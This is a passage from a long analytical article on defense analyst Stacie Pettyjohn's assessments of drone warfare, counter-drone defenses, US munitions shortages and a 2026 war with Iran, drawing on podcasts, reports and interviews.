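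Pettyjohn and her co-authors therefore recommended a mixed fleet. Most would be "good enough" longer-range drones, cheap enough to lose in large numbers, that would find and strike targets. A smaller number of stealthy drones would watch heavily defended areas and guide missiles fired from far away. They also wanted affordable one-way attack drones with "relatively simple autonomy" to overwhelm the Chinese navy's air defenses and hit the invasion fleet. That recommendation leaves open who would choose which ships to attack, a practical question in a strait full of merchant vessels.

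They suggested that the United States consider storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan before any war, because delivering them under fire would be dangerous and tie up scarce transport. But they acknowledged that doing so would be politically risky.

For Taiwan's own troops, the distances are much shorter. A soldier defending a beach can use an FPV against a landing force as a Ukrainian soldier would, so Pettyjohn and her co-authors wanted Taiwan to build large numbers of them, along with drone boats and underwater drones. Pettyjohn told USNI News in 2024 that this would give the island "a layered defense of uncrewed systems and precision strike". American commanders use the word "hellscape" for a similar plan to disrupt an invasion with masses of uncrewed craft. Pettyjohn and Campbell used the word in a follow-up report in February 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Taiwan should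 create drone swarm asymmetric hellscape to blunt Chinese invasion* (2026), they found that Taiwan still lacked the industry to build enough drones and was spending most of its defense budget on "large, exquisite prestige weapons".

The hard part of the American plan is keeping a long-range drone cheap. On another Hoover Institution podcast, *The Future Hands shaping the US's Unmanned Arsenal*, Pettyjohn explained why missiles become expensive. Long range, sensors that can follow a moving ship and a shape that is harder to see on radar are all desirable, but together they produce "a really high price tag". A drone that can cross hundreds of miles of ocean, find a warship and get past its defenses needs much the same features, so at some point the Pentagon would just be buying another cruise missile.

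On the same program, Scharre preferred to spend more on "the archer rather than the arrow", because a stealthy bomber that can get close can drop cheaper weapons and fly home to reload. This makes sense as long as the bombers and their bases survive, but American aircraft losses were heavy in CNAS's 2023 Taiwan exercise. Scharre and Pettyjohn disagree less than the slogan suggests, since he also saw a role for low-cost drones alongside crewed aircraft.

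Pettyjohn and her co-authors saw the war in Ukraine as a warning about production. Ukraine had pioneered ways of using drones, but Russia had adapted and then built drones on a scale that Ukraine could not match. The United States was betting that it could out-innovate China, partly through Replicator, a program begun in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. China dominates the commercial drone market and would have a larger production advantage over the United States than Russia had over Ukraine.

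The quality of China's military drones is less certain. It is "hard to know exactly what China's doing," Pettyjohn said in *Autonomy Now*. She said China had copied most American designs, and the versions it exported had not proved particularly good. But China was learning from Ukraine and buying more one-way attack drones. It had also reverse-engineered Israel's Harpy, which circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. (The Harpy dates from around 1990, so drones that select their own targets are not entirely new.) CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) also warned that China, which was still developing its swarm capability, might launch swarms against ships from land, sea or air.

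### Layers of defense

In *Countering the Swarm*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) examined how American forces can stop drones, leaving aside the largest drones and the defense of U.S. territory. They found no single weapon that works against every drone and recommended several layers of defense, each making up for the others' weaknesses.

Finding the drone is often the hardest step. Radar is accurate at long range, but the military designed most of its radars to spot fast jets, so they can miss a small, slow drone flying low. Radars also reveal their own position by transmitting. Microphones are cheap and don't reveal their position, and Ukraine listens for Shaheds with a network of them on cell phone towers. But they have a short range, and other noise interferes with them. Cameras can show what kind of drone is coming, except in fog, rain or cloud. Radio receivers can pick up the signals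 between a drone and its pilot, but they can't detect a drone that flies without one.

The outermost defenses are fighter aircraft and the long-range missiles on destroyers, which can hit a drone hundreds of miles from its target. They are too few and too expensive to use on cheap drones for long. Pettyjohn said on At the Boundary that the Navy had fired missiles costing $5 million to $30 million at $50,000 drones. Even short-range missiles cost $450,000 to $1 million, and heat-seeking ones have trouble with small electric drones, which give off little heat.

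Rockets, which are used at closer range, cost less than $20,000 each, so using one against a $50,000 drone would cost the defender less than the attacker. Guns are cheaper still. Pettyjohn particularly likes them because most units already have some, and a shell that bursts near a drone doesn't need a direct hit. But guns have a short range and use up ammunition quickly. Interceptor drones can wait in the air and ram an attacking drone if they are fast enough to catch it. They tend to cost more than simple rockets and less than most missiles.

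Jamming is one of the best defenses against commercial drones because it can cut the pilot's link or disrupt the drone's satellite navigation. Autonomy makes jamming less effective. A drone that can finish its flight alone no longer needs the link, and one that navigates by comparing the ground below with a stored map doesn't need satellites. If a drone never transmits, radio receivers won't detect it. As autonomy improves, defenders therefore have to rely more on weapons that must hit the drone, and most of these can engage only one drone at a time.

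This is why Pettyjohn and Campbell put so much hope in high-power microwaves, which burn out the electronics of everything in their path. They call microwaves the technology "most capable of defeating swarms". Like microwaves, lasers never run out of ammunition, but a laser has to stay on one drone until it burns through, and dust and bad weather weaken the beam. Campbell said Israel's Iron Beam laser is reportedly less affected by the weather, but it too can hit only one target at a time.

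Microwave weapons reach only a few kilometers, so an air base would need several, and if they fail there is no time to try anything else. They can also destroy friendly electronics. Pettyjohn and Campbell credit them with stopping swarms of drones in the Pentagon's two smallest size classes, which go up to 55 pounds, but a Shahed weighs about 440 pounds.

The evidence for microwaves is also weaker than the enthusiasm for them. Pettyjohn said they had "shown good promise in testing". Yet she and Campbell complain in their report that the Pentagon's testing creates "a false sense of confidence", partly because its tests of electromagnetic weapons are unrealistic. Campbell said that prototypes sent to soldiers in the Middle East had been tested on drones much less rugged than Iran's and "weren't up to snuff". Microwaves may well turn out better, but they need to pass the harder tests that Pettyjohn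 and Campbell want.

Whatever defenses the military buys, some drones will get through, so the last layer consists of bunkers, nets, decoys and dispersal. Pettyjohn said the Pentagon always seemed reluctant to pay for these, although they are cheap and often help against missiles too. But a net that can catch an FPV gives little protection from a dropped bomb. A convincing decoy is expensive because it needs the right heat and radar signals, and troops who keep moving and spreading out are harder to supply.

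American forces had done well with what they had. Pettyjohn said that no drone had hit a Navy ship in the Red Sea, and that soldiers in Iraq and Syria who were not air defense specialists had shot down 80 percent of more than 100 drones. But those drones came a few at a time. Even if the same success rate held against a raid of 500, 100 would get through.

Pentagon spending on drone defense had risen without solving the problem. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimated that the Pentagon spent $4.8 billion in 2015 on equipment that could be used against drones, and that this had more than doubled by 2025. These totals include Patriot and other systems designed mainly to stop aircraft and missiles, so they overstate the effort against small drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell wanted large stocks of cheap interceptors and drone-defense training for every unit. Pettyjohn was fairly optimistic that this would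 work because many of the solutions were already available and affordable.

### Drones over Poland

CNAS released the report on September 10, 2025, as NATO was responding to Russian drones over Poland. Counts of the drones range from 17 to 23. According to PBS News Hour's *Putin is mocking Trump, Polish foreign minister says after Russian drone incursion*, this was the first time NATO aircraft had engaged enemy targets in allied airspace. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reported that the alliance sent up Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s and relied on German Patriot systems. A CFR podcast noted that the drones turned out to be unarmed.

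Pettyjohn discussed the incursion with Kofman on CNAS's podcast, in *NATO’s Counter-Drone Conundrum* (2025), and drone defense more widely with the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, in CNAS's *Which Technology Offers the Best Defense Against Drones?* (2025). She was also the guest on Modern War Institute's *Europe's Airspace Violations and the Counterdrone Challenge*. The published summaries don't quote her, so they don't show whether she thought Russia had sent the drones deliberately. CNAS's summary of the Kofman conversation calls NATO's counter-drone capabilities insufficient, and the response in Poland illustrates the problem that her report describes. Some of the alliance's best fighters took off to deal with about twenty cheap drones, which they could do for one night but not every night against hundreds.

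About two weeks later, unidentified drones appeared around airports and military sites in Denmark and temporarily grounded flights at Copenhagen. Most of her layers of defense would be hard to use there, because gunfire, jamming and microwaves all endanger a working airport, and the Danes did not know who was flying the drones or from where.

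## The Iran war and U.S. readiness, 2026

In her early-2025 interview with Tom Nagorski, The Cipher Brief's *What the US Can Learn From Ukraine’s Drone Revolution*, Pettyjohn said the U.S. Army was at least trying to adopt drones. Its chief of staff, General Randy George, had an initiative to give soldiers commercial quadcopters and let them experiment. The Army had chosen a Skydio quadcopter for platoons, was considering a larger Anduril drone called Ghost, and wanted a longer-range model for battalions. But she said its lower-level units were "a long way" from having the scouting and strike drones they needed. She also thought every system would need some protection of its own against drones, in addition to the expensive air defenses that guard larger areas.

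The Pentagon also had to learn to buy drones that might stop being effective within months or even weeks, and then replace them. Pettyjohn thought Replicator was an attempt to do this, but said it was not clear that the Pentagon had made the process permanent.

Replicator's two-year term ended in 2025 without a clear public count of what it had delivered, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over the work. The group's director told senators in March 2026 that it was using new money and faster purchasing rules to "prove out a new way of warfare" (Marks, *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). If the Pentagon was still testing the approach, the process probably hadn't become established, and Pettyjohn's doubt was still reasonable a year later.

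Pettyjohn had become blunter by February 12, 2026, when she and Molly Campbell published the CNAS commentary *America Isn’t Ready for a Drone War*. That week, U.S. personnel near El Paso had tested a laser meant for shooting down drug cartels' drones. Confusion between the Pentagon and the Federal Aviation Administration then led to what Pettyjohn and Campbell called the longest airspace closure since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The problem was more the lack of a settled way to use the laser near civilian aircraft than the laser itself. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had created a task force in August 2025 to field drone defenses quickly, but Pettyjohn and Campbell thought it still had considerable work to do.

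They traced the weakness to the end of the Cold War. According to Small Wars Journal's *America Isn't Ready for a Drone War* (2026), a summary of the commentary, they argued that American forces had grown used to controlling the air and being the only side with long-range weapons, so the Army got rid of most of its short-range air defenses. Sixteen days after the commentary came out, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which had many long-range weapons.

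### Bases within range

Pettyjohn often discussed drones on air during the war. In March, she spoke with Marketplace Tech about the Shahed-136 (CNAS, *How Low-Cost Drones Are Used in Modern Military Strikes*, 2026). In May, she talked about massed drones and "using big weapons to counter little ones", as the summary in CNAS's *Numbers Matter* (2026) puts it, on the Defense & Aerospace Air Power Podcast. In July, she gave NPR's The Indicator three big reasons why the United States was falling behind, though CNAS's announcement, *Why the US Is Losing the Drone War* (2026), doesn't list them.

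Pettyjohn gave her fullest account in an interview with Dave Davies on NPR's Fresh Air, *Why does the U.S. military seem stymied in the war with Iran?* (2026). It aired on August 19, two days after a ceasefire announced in June formally ended.

Pettyjohn described Iran's one-way attack drones as "not-very-good cruise missiles". The Shahed-136 carries a warhead of about 100 pounds for more than 1,500 miles. The smaller Shahed-101, which Iran's allies in Yemen and Iraq have used, carries 20 pounds for about 400 miles. Neither does much damage compared with an American missile. They matter because Iran can afford a lot of them and can reach every American base around the Gulf.

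Pettyjohn said American forces had "essentially vacated" their large bases in Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates because Iran had attacked them so many times. Troops were living and working at scattered sites without the usual support. Iran had hit an AWACS, a radar plane that directs air battles, and tanker aircraft on the ground, which she thought were in Saudi Arabia. Navy ships that would normally have stopped in Bahrain were going elsewhere, some as far as Diego Garcia, about 2,200 miles from the Gulf. In 2021, Pettyjohn had asked Congress for better-protected bases.

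Losing the bases matters more because most Air Force fighters have a short range and need tankers and nearby runways. So to hunt Iran's missile and drone launchers at full intensity again, the United States would have to fly from the bases Iran had made too dangerous to use.

Iran's launchers are hard to destroy because Iran keeps them in underground shelters, drives them out to shoot, and hides them again. American forces have to watch a launcher continuously and hit it before it moves, and Tomahawk and JASSM cruise missiles fly too slowly to do this well. Pettyjohn said the campaign had "pretty notable success" against launchers, but far less than the administration claimed. She gave no count of her own, so her judgment rests on the difficulty of the task.

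She was cautious about attributing the stalemate to the missile shortage. When Davies asked for examples of shortages changing American tactics, she said the president would escalate if the consequences were acceptable, which at present they weren't, but called this "just my supposition". She also said that airpower alone seldom produces a lasting political result, especially when the other side is fighting for its survival. That problem would remain even with full missile stocks and a million drones, so the stalemate isn't good evidence for a drone gap in particular.

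Semafor's *US develops cheaper drones in arms shift* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the United States had lost more than 25 percent of its Reapers in the war. A Reaper, which members of Congress had defended as a bargain in 2021, costs up to $50 million. For that price, Iran could build a thousand Shaheds at $50,000 each.

### What it costs to stop a Shahed

Pettyjohn told NPR that a Shahed costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000, and maybe $70,000 for a better version. The newest Patriot interceptor costs about $3.9 million, which is 195 times the price of a $20,000 Shahed and about 56 times the price of a $70,000 one. A raid of 100 Shaheds at $50,000 each would cost Iran $5 million, and stopping them all with one interceptor each would cost $390 million.

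Using Patriots against Shahed drones is too expensive to sustain for long. According to Pettyjohn, Russia makes more than 6,000 of its version of the Shahed each month. Firing one Patriot at each would cost over $23 billion a month.

Ukraine has reversed the cost ratio between attacker and defender. The PBS correspondent Simon Ostrovsky reported on the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that costs $1,300 to $2,200. A Shahed costs $50,000, 23 to 38 times as much. Even if downing one Shahed took four Stings at the higher price, the defender would spend $8,800. Ostrovsky credits interceptors like the Sting with destroying around 4,000 Shahed-type drones in a year. The American defense industry had largely ignored the technology.

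The cost ratio doesn't account for the drone's target, though. Spending $3.9 million to stop a Shahed is cheap if it threatens people or an AWACS that the Air Force can't soon replace. The updated edition of NPR's *War by remote control, how drones changed modern warfare* (2021) describes a drone strike on six Army reservists in Kuwait, and NPR's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026) opens with American defenses shooting down drones over a residential neighborhood in Erbil, Iraq.

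The ratio also leaves out the time it takes to replace interceptors. Suppose a base has 60 Patriots, and Iran sends 40 Shaheds followed by 30 ballistic missiles. If the crews fire a Patriot at each drone, they have 20 left for the 30 missiles, and at least ten missiles get through even if every shot hits. If a cheaper defense stops the drones, the crews have two Patriots for each missile. Pettyjohn said that American stocks of Patriots and of THAAD, another defense against ballistic missiles, would not recover in the next two to three years.

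An interceptor's price doesn't include the full cost of using it. Pettyjohn thought one of the most useful defenses in the Middle East was a fighter armed with fairly cheap guided rockets. But keeping the fighter in the air isn't cheap, and it flies from the same vulnerable bases that the drones are attacking.

American forces were at least relying less on their best missiles. Destroyer crews had learned in the Red Sea to use their five-inch guns against drones, and the Army had adopted a smaller interceptor called Coyote. Pettyjohn said there still weren't enough of these cheaper weapons. On a Lawfare podcast in March, the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann also wanted low-cost interceptors for "leakers", the drones that get past the first line of defense. Pettyjohn and Campbell had recommended this kind of layered defense in 2025.

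### Why the missiles ran short

Davies asked whether reports of depleted stockpiles were credible, since the White House had dismissed one as fake news. Pettyjohn said they were "absolutely credible for particular types of weapons". The United States still had plenty of guided bombs such as the JDAM, an ordinary bomb with a satellite-guided tail kit, but it was short of long-range missiles and interceptors. Both sides of the public argument can therefore be partly right. An official can truthfully say that the country has deep stocks of precision weapons, even if a commander has too few long-range missiles for targets that aircraft can't safely approach.

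Pettyjohn partly blamed the Pentagon's budget habits. Munitions are small items bought in large numbers, so the services can trim each year's order to protect funding for a ship or an aircraft. They plan to make up the difference the next year, but then trim the order again. Manufacturers see orders swing from no Tomahawks one year to a hundred the next, and they won't keep idle production lines and skilled workers in reserve. When the Pentagon finally wants more, output takes one to two years to rise, and a new missile arrives two and a half to four years after the order.

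The Pentagon had begun to fix this. It had announced plans to buy about a dozen types of critical munitions over five to seven years instead of one year at a time, and that week it had reached new contracts with the manufacturer RTX to expand Tomahawk production. But contracts and money for most of the weapons had been slow to follow. Some of the requested increases were six to twenty times recent purchases, which Pettyjohn called "a pretty extraordinary ask of industry".

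Drones are a separate failure with some of the same causes. The Pentagon likes what Pettyjohn called "gold-plated" weapons and usually asks for a better version of something it already has. This will keep producing better cruise missiles, but rarely a worse one at a fiftieth of the price. Frank Whitworth, a retired vice admiral who ran the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, puts more of the blame on tradition, popular culture and military leaders' emotions in *What's Holding Back America's Drone Revolution?* (2026).

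Small drones have a supply problem as well. The U.S. military is not allowed to use Chinese parts in them, and Pettyjohn estimates that the Chinese company DJI has 70 or 80 percent of the world market for small commercial drones. American companies have less expertise and must find parts elsewhere, so their drones are worse and more expensive. The rule has an obvious security purpose, but it prevents the United States from copying Ukraine's method, which began with cheap commercial parts.

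American troops also get little realistic practice. Davies brought up a Wall Street Journal story about an exercise in Europe in which Ukrainian drone operators beat U.S. forces. An exercise is limited evidence of how troops would fare in combat, but the Ukrainians had the most experience of real drone warfare. Pettyjohn said that Ukrainians had told her for years that NATO training was unrealistic, partly because the United States and many European countries restrict jamming that could disrupt civilian aircraft and phones. She did not think the U.S. military had "fully internalized" how hard it is to gather troops for an attack with so many drones overhead.

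### The Pentagon's case

Pentagon officials dispute the idea that the institution can't change, but not that they need more drones. Owen West, testifying for the department's Drone Dominance effort in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), said new purchasing laws and money from Congress were "enabling the Department to move faster". Price (2026), reporting for NPR in April, described a push to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones. The Throughline episode that described the strike in Kuwait gave the 2027 budget figure for drone dominance as $54 billion.

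That is more than 7 percent of the budget request that Pettyjohn testified about in 2021. If the Pentagon spends it well, her 2025 complaint about lower units could soon be out of date. But plans and purchases don't yet show that units have the drones or can fight with them. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the committee and supports the effort, said both the Pentagon and the American drone industry were "years behind the curve".

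The weapons the Pentagon is buying fastest also differ from those the Iran war has used up. A small attack drone would help an infantry platoon in a fight like Ukraine's, but it can't reach a launcher deep inside Iran from a ship outside the Gulf or shoot down a ballistic missile. Pettyjohn's criticisms concern at least three separate shortages (small drones for ground troops, cheap long-range weapons, and interceptors), and the Pentagon could end the first without much improving the other two.

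Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND, Pettyjohn's former employer, write in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (2026) that large numbers of drones, each costing orders of magnitude less than today's military systems, could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. They describe what drones could do if the Pentagon succeeds, which is consistent with Pettyjohn's view that it hasn't yet.

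Some airpower specialists think people are drawing too broad a lesson from drones. *Quadcopters Do Not Redefine Air Superiority*, a Mitchell Institute podcast episode with the retired Air Force general Dave Deptula and Heather Penney, argues that small lethal drones have changed land warfare but left the contest for control of the air largely unchanged. They don't argue that the United States is keeping up on drones. But if they are right, the Army has a serious gap and the Air Force a much smaller one, and cutting fighters to pay for quadcopters would be a mistake.

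This seems right about quadcopters, but the Shahed is harder to fit into the argument. Iran didn't need to control the air to drive American aircraft from their best bases, because it could attack them on the ground with missiles and long-range drones. Pettyjohn would probably not cut the high end either. In CNAS's *America's Eroding Airpower* (2025), she praised stealthy bombers that can fly through heavy defenses and hit several targets in one mission. She complained that the fleet was shrinking while China and Russia improved their air defenses, and said the United States needed the mass of more low-end drones and missiles to have a chance.

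### The missiles meant for Taiwan

Many of the weapons that American forces fired at Iran, or used to defend against it, are ones they would need against China. Pettyjohn told NPR that even before the war, U.S. forces in her war games typically ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles within seven to ten days, and that air defense and land-attack missiles ran short too. She and her colleagues helped design those games, so the results aren't independent of her views. Still, it is hard to dispute that the shortage got worse between February and August, because the stockpiles shrank.

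Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also sees a danger to deterrence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Missile Shortage, With Michael Horowitz*, he said, "You never want an adversary to wake up and say, hey, today's the day." Pettyjohn called the missile shortage a "huge problem" for Taiwan, but she did not think China would attack just because the United States was busy elsewhere.

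Pettyjohn returned to the subject alongside another guest on the podcast *We Go High, We Go Low*. In its description of the episode, CNAS (2026) calls drones "slow missiles" and asks what munitions stocks the United States would need to defend Taiwan after the Iran war. Cheap drones are an obvious part of any answer, though Pettyjohn told NPR that because of the distances in the Pacific, "they're not going to be super cheap."

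The war was more encouraging for Taiwan itself. The Strait of Hormuz probably holds lessons for the island, a question raised on a Stimson Center podcast that linked to Pettyjohn and Campbell's "Hellscape Taiwan." Iran is far weaker than the United States, yet Pettyjohn said that it had closed the strait and that American troops who seized islands there would be "sitting ducks" for missiles and drones on the nearby coast. She wants Taiwan to be able to do much the same to a Chinese invasion fleet. The comparison is imperfect because Iran has far more territory than Taiwan in which to hide launchers.

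Pettyjohn expected Iran, whose weapons were cheaper, to rearm faster than the United States. Iran was receiving drones from Russia, which it had taught to make them in 2022, and reportedly ingredients for rocket fuel from China. She thought Washington would eventually have to accept a deal that left Iran with at least de facto control of the strait, though she began that forecast with "I'm not sure".

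### Evolution or revolution, again

In *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?*, an October 2026 episode of the War on the Rocks podcast, Horowitz, Pettyjohn and colleagues (2026) discussed whether a revolution in warfare was under way and whether it mattered. Pettyjohn had answered the first question in 2024, when she called drones in Ukraine an evolution. The episode's published description gives only the questions, so her remarks to NPR two months earlier are better evidence of whether she had changed her view.

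Pettyjohn's assessment of what drones were doing in Ukraine changed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, she wrote that howitzers did the damage and that drones mostly helped them aim. By August 2026, she was calling FPV drones one of the most common weapons at the front and the kind "that causes the most damage". She also said that Ukraine's long-range drones were causing fuel shortages across Russia and increasingly isolating Crimea, a much larger effect than she had described in early 2025.

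Pettyjohn called the spread of cheap long-range drones "a real shift", because it had given Iran, Russia and even militias weapons that only the United States and other very advanced militaries used to have. But a change in who can strike from far away isn't enough to meet Krepinevich's test for a revolution, and she described a Shahed as basically a cheap cruise missile. She could accept everything that had happened since 2024 and consistently go on calling it evolution. It is less clear whether she still would, and she didn't use the word "evolution" or "revolution" with Davies.
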